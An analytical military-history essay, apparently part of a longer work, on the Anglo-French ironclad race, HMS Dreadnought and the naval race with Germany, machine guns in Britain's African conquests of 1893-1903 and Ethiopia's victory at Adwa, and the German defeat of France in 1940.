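In China, steamers had let the Royal Navy attack places that once seemed out of reach. By the late 1850s the French could threaten the dockyards of southern England in the same way, using armoured ships that Britain did not yet have. Over the next fifty years Britain's battle fleet became obsolete twice, first because of a French design and then because of a British one. Britain still had the world's strongest navy when war began in 1914.

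### Why wooden battleships became vulnerable

For two centuries navies had measured their strength by counting wooden sailing battleships, and a forty-year-old ship could still fight. Shell guns, steam and iron armour ended this within a few decades.

A solid cannonball made a hole that the crew could often plug, but a shell could burst inside the hull and set the ship on fire. In the early 1820s a French artillery officer, Henri-Joseph Paixhans, proposed arming small steamers with large shell guns and protecting them with metal. He hoped to cancel Britain's advantage in trained seamen (Breemer, *The Great Race*, 2011). France introduced shell guns across its fleet in 1837, and Britain adopted them two years later. In November 1853 a Russian squadron firing shells destroyed a Turkish one at Sinope, on the Black Sea, with almost no loss to itself.

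The first naval steamers could not replace battleships because their paddle wheels were easy to hit and took up space needed for guns. The screw propeller solved both problems in the 1840s, since it worked underwater and left the ship's sides free.

Armour took longer. In tests during the 1840s, iron plates stopped shot no better than oak did and threw off worse splinters. But in October 1855, during the Crimean War, three French floating batteries with four inches of wrought iron on their sides helped silence a Russian fort at Kinburn. They took many hits without serious damage.

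Lambert (1998) argues in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that armour mattered at first mainly because it exposed naval dockyards to attack. Steam let heavy warships come close to shore, and armour let them stay and fight because the guns in the forts were too small to damage them. A fleet that lost its dockyards would soon be unable to repair or replace its ships.

### The *Gloire* and the *Warrior*

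Napoleon III's government ordered the *Gloire*, the first seagoing ironclad, in March 1858. Britain ordered the *Warrior* in reply fourteen months later. Lambert gives these dates:

| | *Gloire* | *Warrior* |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 4 March 1858 | 11 May 1859 |
| Laid down | March 1858 | 25 May 1859 |
| Launched | 24 November 1859 | 29 December 1860 |
| In service | August 1860 | 24 October 1861 |

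The *Gloire* was a wooden ship of 5,630 tons with iron-plated sides. Its designer, Dupuy de Lôme, said one such ship in a wooden fleet would be like a lion among sheep. The *Warrior* was iron throughout, displaced over 9,000 tons and was faster. Both ships had armour 4½ inches thick, but the *Warrior*'s covered only 56 percent of its hull.

Britain had deliberately let France go first. Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of British warships, argued that a country with such a large fleet should not introduce an expensive new type until a rival forced it to, and should then respond at once. The Admiralty had a design for a wooden-hulled ironclad ready in March 1858, the month France ordered the *Gloire*, but saw no reason to start a race.

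Napoleon III wanted British support for changing Europe's borders, and hoped that a threatening fleet would get it. In 1860 his ambassador in London warned that Britain's dockyards would be destroyed if Britain did not back France over the future of Romania. Late that year France ordered ten more ironclads. When the news reached London in February 1861, the admirals on the Board of Admiralty feared that France might command the Channel by the spring of 1862.

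### How Britain caught up

Britain had more places to build ships than France did. The Admiralty's spokesman in the House of Commons said that Britain's private yards could build almost any number of iron hulls. The French programme of 1860 took up all of France's capacity. The Royal Dockyards also had nine unfinished wooden battleships, most of which already had engines, and in 1861 the Admiralty began converting some of them into ironclads. The first, the *Royal Oak*, was ready in May 1863. France had ordered the *Provence*, one of the ships the *Royal Oak* was meant to match, six months before the British conversion began, but did not complete it until 1865.

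Britain also produced more than four times as much pig iron as France. Breemer disagrees with historians who think a shortage of iron forced the French to use wooden hulls. France made 872,000 tons in 1858, and an all-iron *Gloire* would have needed only about 2,000. Breemer thinks it at least as likely that Dupuy de Lôme was experimenting with different ways of building. Lambert says France chose wood partly because it was cheap and needed no new shipyard equipment. British plate was at least 25 percent stronger than French plate, and by the mid-1860s British guns could pierce any French armour.

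Britain's government could pay for all this without much strain. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, encouraged fears of a French invasion to win support for spending. William Gladstone, who ran the Treasury, raised income tax from five pence in the pound to nine in 1859 and to ten in 1860, but opposed borrowing. Palmerston still got a loan for forts around the dockyards. In 1861 he wanted another for ironclads, but the cabinet decided that the existing budget could cover them. Ironclads cost about £1 million a year, and the wooden ships they replaced would have cost at least £600,000. Good credit therefore helped mainly by letting Britain fund forts at the same time. In December 1861 Napoleon III gave up the power to raise extra money without his parliament, and the French programme slowed.

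Krepinevich's essay for The National Interest adds that France, as a continental power, could never concentrate its resources on a navy as Britain could.

Britain's naval superiority over France in the mid-1860s was mostly in guns, armour and the ability to build more ironclads, rather than in numbers. Lambert concludes that Britain had recovered undisputed superiority at sea by 1864, but his own list of completion dates makes this less certain. Leaving out coastal and small ironclads, France had six in service at the end of 1862 and Britain had four. Britain moved ahead in February 1864, but at the end of 1865 France again had more, by eleven to nine. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* gives Britain eleven ironclads to France's five in 1864, but the British total must include smaller vessels.

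For about two years, then, France had more seagoing ironclads than Britain. The dockyard forts would have been little help, since little of the work on them was finished when Palmerston died in 1865. Britain still had a large wooden fleet and some ironclads of its own, so a French attack might well have failed. Britain also benefited because Napoleon wanted to put pressure on it rather than fight it.

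### HMS *Dreadnought*

By 1900 battleships had steel armour and guns in rotating turrets. A typical battleship carried four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller guns. Its piston engines risked breaking down if they ran at full speed for long.

Gunners corrected their aim by watching the splashes of shells that missed. At long range they could not easily tell which splash came from which size of gun, so the smaller guns made the big ones harder to aim. HMS *Dreadnought* avoided this by carrying ten 12-inch guns and no intermediate ones. It could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as an older ship. It was also the first battleship with turbines, in which steam spins a set of blades instead of pushing pistons. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the turbines let it steam continuously at almost 21 knots, while older battleships typically reached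 15 to 18.

Portsmouth Dockyard laid down the *Dreadnought* in October 1905 and completed it in December 1906. It built the ship this quickly partly by using guns and turrets meant for other ships. The United States laid down its first two comparable battleships in December 1906 and finished them in 1910.

Britain had the most to lose from making older battleships obsolete, since it owned the most. One reason to do it anyway was that other countries were close behind. The Italian engineer Vittorio Cuniberti had published the idea of an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and Japan and the United States were planning their own. Japan laid down the *Satsuma* in 1905, but was short of 12-inch guns and had to arm the ship mostly with 10-inch guns.

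Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became head of the Royal Navy in 1904, also had to save money. In *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, Ross (2010) argues that Fisher did not really want a new generation of battleships. He thought torpedoes and submarines were making them too vulnerable, and preferred the battlecruiser, which had heavy guns, thinner armour and more speed. The naval budget for 1905–06 included only one battleship but four large cruisers, one of which the government later cancelled. Ross suggests that Fisher still built the *Dreadnought* first because a battleship would persuade sceptics that turbines worked, the public would not give up battleships quickly, and he could control the pace of work at Portsmouth. Fisher may also have hoped that building it quickly would discourage rivals.

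Britain's first dreadnought, completed in 1906, did not discourage Germany, which completed its own first four in 1909. Andrea and Mauro Gilli have contrasted Germany's speed with China's much slower attempts to match modern American fighter aircraft.

### The race with Germany

The list of ships in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* gives the following totals for dreadnoughts and battlecruisers:

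| Year | Britain completed | Germany completed | British total | German total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1907 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1909 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 1910 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1911 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| 1912 | 11 | 5 | 25 | 16 |
| 1913 | 2 | 1 | 27 | 17 |
| 1914 | 7 | 5 | 34 | 22 |

The last row includes ships finished after the war began in August 1914. At the outbreak, Britain had 29 and Germany had 17.

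Germany came closest to matching Britain in dreadnoughts at the end of 1911, when it had more than three quarters as many. Admiral Tirpitz had planned for a fleet two thirds the size of Britain's, which he thought would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. But Parliament had already approved eight more dreadnoughts for 1909–10, up from two the year before, and Britain completed eleven in 1912. By the outbreak of war, Germany had fallen to 59 percent of the British total, below Tirpitz's target.

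The new ships did not save money, if that was Fisher's aim, and keeping this lead was expensive. British naval spending rose from £31 million in 1907–08 to nearly £53 million in 1913–14, according to the Churchill Archives Centre's *Exercise 4*. The *Dreadnought* had cost about £1.8 million, but the *Queen Elizabeth*, which the navy planned in 1912, cost £4 million.

### Did the *Dreadnought* restart the race?

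Critics at the time accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's lead in battleships by making the existing ones obsolete. The historian John Brooks makes a modern version of this argument, which Ross summarizes. Brooks thinks Britain should have kept to its old policy of waiting for someone else to innovate and then building faster. In his view, an improved version of the existing type would have been safe enough and would have delayed the next round of the naval race with Germany.

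Others see the *Dreadnought* as one step in a process already under way. Germany had begun its naval expansion with laws passed in 1898 and 1900, years before the ship existed. According to Seligmann and Morgan-Owen, in *Evolution or Revolution?*, a recent group of historians holds that Fisher was adapting a navy that was constantly changing anyway, and rejects the claim that he had a secret plan to replace battleships. In *Naval History by Conspiracy Theory*, Seligmann points out that Fisher created a new Home Fleet, made up mainly of the newest battleships, and based it on the North Sea. That is hard to reconcile with Ross's view that Fisher wanted to move away from battleships, although he could have disliked them and still used the ones he had.

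The figures partly support both sides. According to Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament, Britain completed 27 battleships between 1899 and 1905 and Germany completed 14, a ratio of almost two to one. Between 1906 and July 1912, Britain completed 18 battleships and five battlecruisers, and Germany completed 14 and three. Britain's advantage in new construction did shrink after the *Dreadnought*, but it would have shrunk somewhat anyway, because Germany's laws already committed it to a fleet of 38 battleships.

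The *Dreadnought* probably made much of Britain's existing lead irrelevant sooner, rather than starting the rivalry. Whether building it then was a mistake depends on how long Britain could safely have waited. Britain had waited successfully in 1858, and in 1906 it could build a battleship much faster than the United States could, so Brooks has a reasonable case. Ross replies that another slow battleship would have been pointless when much faster battlecruisers were already on order, but this does not answer the argument about provoking Germany.

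### Expensive ships, familiar navies

Horowitz argues that the new battleships were expensive but required less reorganization than many other innovations, which suited rich countries that already had large navies. Britain fits this account well. Ironclads and dreadnoughts needed new engines, guns and docks, but the Royal Navy could put them in the same squadrons, under the same officers, as the ships they replaced. Nobody's rank depended on the old ships, whereas the Mamluk sultans had needed to build up an infantry that their own cavalry hated.

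Horowitz also sees an advantage for newcomers. According to a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, he argues that the gap between old and new ships helped Germany gain on Britain because Germany had no large outdated fleet to rebuild or abandon. The advantage was only partial, since Germany's own 14 fairly new battleships also lost much of their value.

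A new weapon can thus make a fleet obsolete without bringing down the country that owns it. Britain's strength at sea came partly from its existing ships, but also from its shipyards, ironworks, taxes and trained crews, which the new designs left intact. Britain also had time to use these to build new ships. Nobody attacked it while France was ahead in ironclads, and Britain itself launched the next major design, HMS Dreadnought, in 1906. During the First World War, the British fleet kept Germany's battleships in harbour for most of the war. Germany did far more damage with submarines, which the French navy had done much to develop.

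## Machine guns and the conquest of Africa, 1893–1903

Germany could build its own equivalent of HMS *Dreadnought* within three years because it had the shipyards and steelworks. Few African states had comparable industry when European armies invaded them in the 1890s. Between 1893 and 1903 Britain destroyed three of the strongest: the Ndebele kingdom in what is now Zimbabwe, the Mahdist state in Sudan, and the Sokoto Caliphate in what is now northern Nigeria. The invaders had Maxim guns, the first fully automatic machine guns, in all three wars. But Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896, and the West African ruler Samori Touré held out against France for about sixteen years.

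### How the Maxim gun worked

Earlier rapid-fire guns, such as the Gatling, fired only while someone turned a crank. In 1884 the American-born inventor Hiram Maxim built a gun powered by its own recoil. When a cartridge fired, the barrel and the block that closed its rear end slid back a short distance together. The block then unlocked and kept moving, pulling the empty case out of the barrel and a fresh cartridge out of a canvas belt. This movement also stretched a spring, which then pulled the block forward to push the new cartridge into the barrel. The gun fired again if the gunner was still pressing the trigger. A jacket of water cooled the barrel.

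A Maxim could fire 550 to 600 rounds a minute. A trained soldier with a magazine rifle, which held several cartridges and reloaded with the pull of a bolt, could fire perhaps 15 aimed shots a minute. One Maxim could therefore fire as many rounds a minute as nearly forty riflemen, although it would empty its 250-round belt in under half a minute.

### The Ndebele kingdom, 1893

The Ndebele had dominated their neighbours for about half a century. Their king, Lobengula, knew what European guns could do to massed warriors and tried to avoid a war. In October 1893 the British South Africa Company, which Cecil Rhodes ran under a royal charter, invaded anyway. Its main column had about 700 men, five Maxims, three other rapid-fire guns and two cannon.

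When the column halted, the men drew their wagons into a ring called a laager, much as the Hussites and Ottomans had done. About 5,000 Ndebele attacked a laager near the Shangani River on the night of 25 October. The column lost four men and killed about 1,500. On 1 November a larger Ndebele force charged three times at Bembezi and lost perhaps 2,500. The Company's men occupied the capital, Bulawayo, on 4 November, ten days after the first battle. Lobengula fled and died early in 1894, and the Company took over his country.

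The Ndebele had guns too. The Company had paid Lobengula for mining rights partly with 1,000 modern breech-loading rifles, and by some estimates he had 20,000 riflemen. But the riflemen had little training in shooting, and most of his army still fought with spears.

### The Mahdist state, 1896–1899

In 1883 the Mahdists destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men that had artillery and hand-operated machine guns and was led by a British officer, William Hicks. By 1885 they had driven Egypt out of Sudan. Their ruler in the 1890s was the Khalifa Abdallahi, the successor of the religious leader who had founded their state.

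Herbert Kitchener began the reconquest in June 1896 with an Anglo-Egyptian army. He advanced slowly up the Nile with gunboats, and his engineers built a railway across the desert to supply him. He reached the Mahdist capital, Omdurman, in September 1898 with 25,800 men. They had 44 cannon and 20 Maxims on land, and the gunboats carried another 36 cannon and 24 Maxims.

On 2 September, between 35,000 and 50,000 Mahdists attacked this army in daylight over open ground. About 12,000 of them died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side. The Khalifa escaped, but British-led troops killed him in November 1899. The Mahdists lost their capital 27 months after the first battle and their ruler almost three and a half years after it.

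### The Sokoto Caliphate, 1903

The Sokoto Caliphate, a federation of emirates, had no standing army and relied on walled cities and on cavalry led by local nobles. Frederick Lugard, the British High Commissioner, had already taken several outlying emirates. A history of Sokoto on webPulaaku reports that nobody explained the seizure of one, Adamawa, to the sultan before or after it happened.

Lugard's troops reached Kano, the caliphate's great trading city, on 3 February 1903 with four 75-millimetre cannon and four Maxims. According to the commander's report in The London Gazette (1903), Kano's walls were forty feet thick at the base and the shells had no effect on them. The attackers then found a gate they could see clearly, blew it open and stormed the city. The London Gazette records about 300 defenders killed and 14 attackers wounded.

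About 690 soldiers went on to Sokoto, the capital, and faced perhaps 6,000 men on 15 March. One attacker and about 100 defenders died. In a telegram that the colonial secretary read out in Parliament, Lugard described the resistance as "feeble" (Hansard, 1903). The sultan, Attahiru I, fled, and Lugard installed another within a week. Britain defeated the caliphate about six and a half weeks after starting the march on Kano, but it had been fighting parts of the caliphate since 1897.

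The contrast with Ethiopia's victory at Adwa is large, even though several of these numbers are rough estimates:

| Battle | Invaders | Defenders | Invaders killed | Defenders killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shangani, 1893 | 700 | 5,000 | 4 | 1,500 |
| Adwa, 1896 | 14,500–17,800 | 73,000–100,000 | about 6,000 | 3,900–7,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 35,000–50,000 | 48 | 12,000 |
| Sokoto, 1903 | 690 | about 6,000 | 1 | about 100 |

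### What the machine guns contributed

In all of these armies, the riflemen together could fire more bullets than the Maxims. At the Shangani, five Maxims could in theory fire about 2,900 rounds a minute, while 700 men firing ten rounds each could fire 7,000. This overstates the rifles' advantage, because the whole column could not shoot at once and tired or frightened men aim badly. Still, the Maxims seem unlikely to have done most of the killing at Omdurman, where thousands of British infantry had magazine rifles. Kitchener's artillery also opened fire at nearly 3,000 yards, well before rifles or Maxims could do much, and fire from a gunboat saved his camel corps when Mahdist forces were about to cut it off.

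A small fight in the Sokoto campaign shows what rifles could do without machine guns. The report in The London Gazette mentions no Maxim gun. On 26 February 1903, a much larger force from Kano caught Lieutenant Wright and 45 mounted infantrymen in thick bush. Wright formed a square around the horses, and his men held their fire until the enemy was within fifty yards. After two hours of charges, 65 Kano horsemen lay dead close to the square, and one of Wright's men was wounded.

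Discipline mattered as much as the rifles. In 1906 rebels at Satiru, near Sokoto, charged another group of mounted infantry from the same force before it had formed up properly. Although Lugard called the rebels "ill-armed" in his dispatch in The London Gazette (1907), they killed 25 of the group's 69 soldiers and three British officials and officers.

Machine guns were much less useful against walls. In May 1903 Captain Sword followed the fugitive sultan to the walled town of Burmi with 130 men and two Maxims. The London Gazette (1905) reports that hundreds of men rushed out to attack his square and suffered heavy losses. Sword then tried to enter the town and failed. The colonial secretary told Parliament that Sword had no artillery, and that four of his soldiers had died and about sixty were wounded (Hansard). A column of about 530 took Burmi on 27 July. It lost 11 killed and 72 wounded,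 and about 700 defenders died, including the former sultan, according to The Spectator (1903).

The Maxim gun was therefore most valuable when an invader could choose a strong position and wait for an attack. In April 1898 Kitchener stormed a fortified Mahdist camp on the Atbara River, and 83 of his men were killed. At Omdurman his army faced about three times as many Mahdists as at the Atbara but mostly held its position, and only 48 were killed. More than two fifths of those deaths were in one regiment of lancers that charged and fought hand to hand.

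Better tactics would have helped the defenders, but perhaps not enough. Some of the Khalifa's commanders wanted to attack at night, when Kitchener's guns would have been less effective. The Ndebele did attack at night at the Shangani, and still lost badly. They had more success in December 1893, when they trapped a patrol that had become separated from the column and its Maxims, and killed 34 of the 37 men. But the patrol was tiny, so its lack of machine guns was not the only reason it lost.

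### Ethiopia and the battle of Adwa

The Mahdists and Ethiopia had been close military rivals. The Ethiopian emperor Yohannes IV died fighting the Mahdists in 1889, which allowed Menelik II to take the throne. Menelik defeated a European invasion in 1896, and the Mahdist state fell to another soon afterward.

Menelik had bought arms on a large scale. Macmillan's textbook *Ways of the World with Sources* lists Russia, France, Germany, Britain and Italy as suppliers. Forgotten Weapons' *The Gras in Ethiopia* adds that Russia wanted to help a fellow Orthodox country and France wanted to block Italy. By one estimate on the website Weapons and Warfare, Menelik's army may have had 100,000 breech-loading rifles by 1896. He also had several dozen cannon, some quick-firing.

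The war began over the 1889 Treaty of Wuchale. Italy claimed the treaty made Ethiopia its protectorate, but the Ethiopian version did not make it one. Italy may have hoped that Menelik's regional lords would stay out of the war, but most of the important ones joined him, including Ras Mengesha of Tigray, whom the Italians had beaten early in 1895. In December an Ethiopian force of about 30,000 destroyed an Italian outpost of 2,350 men at Amba Alagi.

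The main Italian army advanced on Adwa during the night of 29 February 1896. Its brigades lost contact with one another in the hills, partly because their map was poor, and the Ethiopians defeated them separately the next day. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and nearly 3,900 became prisoners. Italy then recognized Ethiopia's sovereignty and gave up its claims under the treaty, as 1914-1918-online records. Italy kept its colony of Eritrea.

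The Ethiopians probably could not have won at Adwa without modern rifles, but the battle was not a fair test of the Maxim, because the Italians relied mainly on rifles and 56 cannon. Menelik also had at least four men for every Italian soldier, while the Khalifa had fewer than two for each of Kitchener's. The Italians might have done better by waiting, since Menelik's army was running out of food. Italy was also a weaker opponent than Britain, with less money and less willingness to try again. Even with the same modern weapons, the Ethiopians might have lost to Kitchener.

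### Samori Touré, 1882–1898

Samori Touré ruled an empire in what is now Guinea, southern Mali and northern Ivory Coast. The French first fought him in 1882. He bought modern rifles through British Sierra Leone, and his blacksmiths learned to copy French breech-loaders and repair captured ones. His troops had trouble matching French artillery but could fight in smaller groups and avoid massed charges like those that failed at Omdurman.

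When the French advanced on his capital in the early 1890s, Samori moved his state east. His army burned crops and villages as it withdrew so that the French could not live off the land. It also conquered new territory for him to rule. The move hurt him because it took him farther from his arms suppliers on the coast. In 1898 hunger weakened his army during another retreat, and the French captured him that September.

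The sixteen years include long truces. France signed treaties with Samori in the 1880s while it fought other opponents, so the length of his resistance partly reflects French priorities. In 1887–88 he besieged the city of Sikasso without success, and many of his subjects rebelled against his demands for men and supplies. Rifles and room to retreat helped him hold out longer, but he had no secure supply of arms from abroad and France kept renewing its attacks.

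### The Brussels Act

European governments began to restrict African access to modern guns in the middle of these wars. The General Act of the Brussels Conference, which they signed on 2 July 1890, was officially a treaty against the slave trade. *General Act—Slave Trade*, the American text in Statutes at Large, lists seventeen signatories, including the United States, the Ottoman Empire and Zanzibar. It also includes limits on firearms among several ways to fight slavery, along with railways, steamboats, telegraph lines and mobile columns of troops.

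The arms ban covered Africa from 20 degrees north to 22 degrees south, along with islands within 100 nautical miles of the coast. Importers had to put guns in public warehouses. Governments could let ordinary buyers, including African rulers, take out common gunpowder and smooth-bored flintlocks, a type of gun that European armies had abandoned half a century earlier. Governments had to refuse rifles, breech-loaders and their cartridges except in limited cases, such as arms for their own forces or for a licensed traveller's protection (The London Gazette prints the rules in English).

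The slave trade was a real concern, since raiders used guns, but the ban also protected the colonial powers from well-armed opponents. Brahm (2021), in *Banning the sale of modern firearms in Africa*, says the ban served those powers' shared interests and traces it partly to a naval blockade of East Africa. *Zoning Control* (2022) goes further, arguing that the Act provided a legal justification for dividing up the continent.

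The ban's effects are hard to measure. Dealers could change routes or sail under another flag, and officials could not watch long inland borders. On an expedition in south-eastern Nigeria that ended in March 1902, British columns destroyed 25,000 rifles and cap-guns, all of them contraband (The London Gazette). Some powers later agreed by treaty to suspend all imports of firearms for Africans in one zone for four years (FCDO, 1908), which suggests that the first ban had not worked well.

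In the Sokoto region, though, modern rifles were scarce. The London Gazette describes a charge in 1902 by about 700 men who fired very little and tried to get close enough to use swords and spears. The treaty may have contributed to the scarcity, but the region was also far from the coast, and rifles were expensive.

Ethiopia lay inside the zone. Menelik had asked Italy to represent him at the conference and, in the same letter, to make sure his state could still get "the necessary arms and ammunition". In *Baron Fava to Mr. Gresham*, Fava, the Italian ambassador in Washington, passed on his foreign minister's complaint that Menelik had broken his promises and returned to slave raiding. The minister urged the other signatories to stop sending Menelik weapons. The slaving charge had some basis, but Italy was also preparing to force its protectorate on him.

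France and Russia had signed the Act too, but neither wanted Italy to control Ethiopia. Arms kept arriving through the Red Sea coast and the eastern city of Harar. Italy itself had sold Menelik rifles until relations broke down. Like export controls on AI chips today, the ban depended on cooperation among suppliers, who disagreed about Ethiopia.

### Quinine, steamers and African soldiers

Some explanations of the conquests put less weight on weapons and more on medicine. Early in the nineteenth century, disease killed nearly half of the European soldiers in some places in West Africa each year. Quinine greatly reduced the death rate. In 1854 a British expedition went up the Niger by steamer, took the drug regularly and lost none of its European members.

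Quinine had been in use for decades by 1893, so it cannot explain why these states fell when they did. It allowed European officers to serve in the tropics, but most of the soldiers were African, and it did nothing for many of the illnesses soldiers caught. Casualty lists in The London Gazette show that disease killed 52 soldiers and carriers on the Kano and Sokoto expedition, while wounds killed one man. The commander blamed most of the sickness on chest complaints from the cold, dry Harmattan wind.

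In Sudan, steamers carried supplies and guns right up to Omdurman. They also helped the British move around the Niger, and Lugard wrote one of his 1902 dispatches aboard a stern-wheeler (The London Gazette, 1903). Steamers could not reach Kano or Bulawayo. The troops who marched on Kano depended on porters, and the army used up the Niger valley's normal supply of them before the campaign ended.

African soldiers were more important than quinine or steamers. Egyptians and Sudanese made up 17,600 of Kitchener's 25,800 men. Nearly all the ordinary soldiers who took Sokoto were African, and the French recruited heavily among the Bambara of the middle Niger after taking Bambara country from its previous conquerors. Italy relied on Eritrean troops, who made up more than nine tenths of its force in one battle in 1895. Using African soldiers let European governments fight cheaply and avoid the heavy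 losses of their own men that might have turned voters against the wars.

Division among the defenders also helped the British. Sokoto's emirates never fought as one army. After Kano fell, its emir abandoned his followers, who then argued over whether to fight or submit. OnWar attributes much of Lugard's success to his practice of ruling through defeated emirs, which gave them a reason to accept British authority. The Mamluk officers who joined Selim had received much the same offer.

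Local recruits and divided opponents explain how such small armies could hold such large areas, which they could not have done with Maxims alone. But the weapons contributed to both advantages. Britain could recruit African soldiers partly because it could pay and arm them, and emirs submitted partly because they expected to lose.

### Resistance after the conquest

Conquest did not always end the fighting. The Ndebele rebelled in March 1896, and many of the Shona, who had not been part of Lobengula's army, joined them. This time they attacked scattered farms and mines and then withdrew into hills and caves, where a Maxim had few targets. The war lasted about nineteen months, until October 1897, whereas in 1893 the Company had taken Bulawayo ten days after the first battle.

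British rule lasted longer in Sokoto partly because the British had allied with the old elite. When news of the disaster at Satiru reached Sokoto in 1906, people thought only one British sergeant was left alive. The sultan's sons nevertheless led horsemen to defend the British fort. Lugard received the news by telegraph within 36 hours and had more than 500 soldiers at Satiru in less than a month.

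Resistance lasted much longer in Somaliland, where there was no comparable capital to seize. Mohammed Abdullah Hassan began fighting foreign rule there at the end of the nineteenth century. The British and Ethiopians chased him into Italian territory in 1903–04, but he recovered. Omniatlas' *Sub-Saharan Africa 1903* recounts that his movement survived until 1920, when Britain attacked it with bombers.

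## Tanks, radios and the fall of France, 1940

Most of the African rulers who lost to armies with Maxim guns could not have built the guns themselves. France, by contrast, had more tanks than Germany in 1940, and many French tanks had thicker armour. Germany attacked on 10 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

The defeat time was therefore about six weeks, but the preparation time was about 24 years, counting from Britain's first use of tanks in 1916. Krepinevich's essay in The National Interest describes the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where the British used nearly 500 tanks together with aircraft and broke the German line on a twelve-kilometre front within hours. They had not expected to succeed so quickly and had no plan to exploit the breakthrough.

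### Tanks, aircraft and radios

France had over 3,200 tanks for the campaign and Germany had about 2,400, according to World of Tanks' *The Chieftain's Hatch*. The British and Belgians also had some tanks, and the Allies together had nearly twice as many artillery pieces as the Germans. The most common French tank, the Renault R35, had good armour for its size, but its gun was weak and it was not much faster than a man on foot.

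Germany did have more aircraft, by some counts nearly twice as many. But in *Germany's new form of war*, the historian Adam Tooze calls this advantage a "bare superiority", which the Germans gained by taking the great risk of committing their whole air force to the first assault.

The largest difference in equipment was in radios. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940* credits General Heinz Guderian with the decision to put them in German tanks. Four out of five French S35 tanks had no radio, according to The National Interest's *France Had a Tank That Could Have Crushed Hitler's Best*, and the S35's commander had to work the gun as well as direct the crew.

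Byford notes in *The Battle of France, May 1940* that radios were available, but the French army still relied mainly on the telephone. The Maginot Line, a belt of fortifications along the German border, had left little money for other modernization. France therefore had good access to the new weapons, apart from some gaps caused by its own decisions.

### Panzer divisions and the Ardennes

A German panzer division combined tanks with infantry, artillery, engineers and anti-tank guns under one commander. The historian Robert Doughty describes this kind of division as a natural development of First World War methods, in a chapter of *Challenging the United States Symmetrically and Asymmetrically* (Matthews, 1998). France had armoured divisions too, but it spread many of its tanks out to support the infantry.

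German commanders told their subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. They also led from near the front, where they could see what was happening, and sent orders by radio. A HistoryNet review of Karl-Heinz Frieser's history of the campaign reports that the Germans had at least twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French. German units usually acted on orders within minutes, while French units rarely took less than two or three days.

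The Allies expected the main attack to come through Belgium, north of the Maginot Line. The Germans encouraged this belief by advancing in the north, but sent seven of their ten panzer divisions through the Ardennes, a hilly forest that the French thought tanks could not easily cross. The German staff began to study this route seriously only after a German aircraft came down in Belgium on 10 January 1940 and the French obtained part of an earlier plan from it.

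The advance nearly went wrong on the first day, when one company of Belgian light infantry delayed a panzer division at the village of Bodange. Guderian's corps reached the river Meuse at Sedan on 12 May and attacked across it the next day. The French had hardly more than two regiments on that stretch of the river, but only one of the six main German crossings succeeded at once. Another succeeded after several attempts, and elsewhere two squads got across and made a small bridgehead.

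German aircraft attacked the French positions for hours that morning. They did little physical damage, but they wore down the defenders, who were mostly older, poorly trained reservists. Rumours of German tanks then caused a panic, although Guderian had no tanks across the river yet. His engineers finished one bridge during the night, and the first tank regiment completed its crossing at eight the next morning.

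On 14 May the Allies tried to bomb the bridgehead. By Byford's figures, they flew 250 sorties, while the Germans flew 814 and had also brought up 200 anti-aircraft guns. The Royal Air Force lost 44 aircraft in 72 sorties.

The German tanks still needed infantry. At Chagny on 15 May, a French rifle company with some cavalry and anti-tank guns turned back most of a panzer division's tanks, because the Germans had separated the tanks from their infantry. The tanks got through only when German infantry threatened the French from behind. Doughty credits the infantry more than the tanks or the aircraft for the German success at Sedan.

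### Slow orders and a misplaced reserve

General Huntziger, who commanded the French army at Sedan, did not expect a crossing before 18 May, because a French army would have needed that long to prepare one. His superiors were even less able to react quickly. General Gamelin, the French commander-in-chief, refused to use radio. His orders passed through separate headquarters by telephone, by motorcycle courier or in person.

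Reports travelled slowly as well. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* describes German soldiers crossing the Meuse farther north, at Houx, before midnight on 12 May. The French corps commander heard about the crossing at seven the next morning, and the army commander did not know how serious it was until that evening. At Sedan, one French counterattack started late on 14 May and another even later the next day.

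Gamelin had also sent his reserve to the wrong place. France's 7th Army was originally meant to wait near Reims, from where it could have moved towards Sedan. In March, Gamelin decided to send it to Breda in the Netherlands to help the Dutch (Robinson 2024, *Time for a Rethink?*). He also increased the force that would advance into the Low Countries from 15 divisions to 30. When the war minister told him on 15 May to counterattack at once, Gamelin replied that he didn't have the reserves.

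The French did have some troops to send, and Doughty lists nine divisions that they moved into the Sedan sector. But these divisions could not close the gap in time, and most of the best Allied units were in Belgium, north of the German advance. The panzer divisions drove about 150 miles and reached the English Channel on 20 May, cutting those units off. The British and French evacuated many of the men from Dunkirk, but General Weygand, who replaced Gamelin, estimated that France had lost at least three quarters of its most modern equipment.

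When the Germans attacked southwards on 5 June, they had 142 divisions against 60 French and 4 British. By then Weygand had the French defending villages from all sides instead of holding a continuous line, and they had learned to use field guns against tanks. One panzer corps lost 80 of the 500 armoured vehicles in its first wave that day. But France no longer had enough troops to use these methods for long.

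### New methods or a lucky gamble?

Krepinevich attributes Germany's victory mainly to its new methods and organization, two of his four elements of a military revolution. He thinks the French army was fatally slow to adapt even after seeing Germany defeat Poland in 1939.

Others put more weight on luck and Allied mistakes. Frieser's *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2013) presents the German plan as a desperate gamble. Germany expected to lose a long war against Britain and France, so it risked nearly everything on one attack. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that if the Allied generals had recognized the plan sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attackers. Ernest May's *Strange Victory* also argues that the Allies were not bound to lose. According to the University of Sydney's summary, May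 thinks their main error was misreading German intentions.

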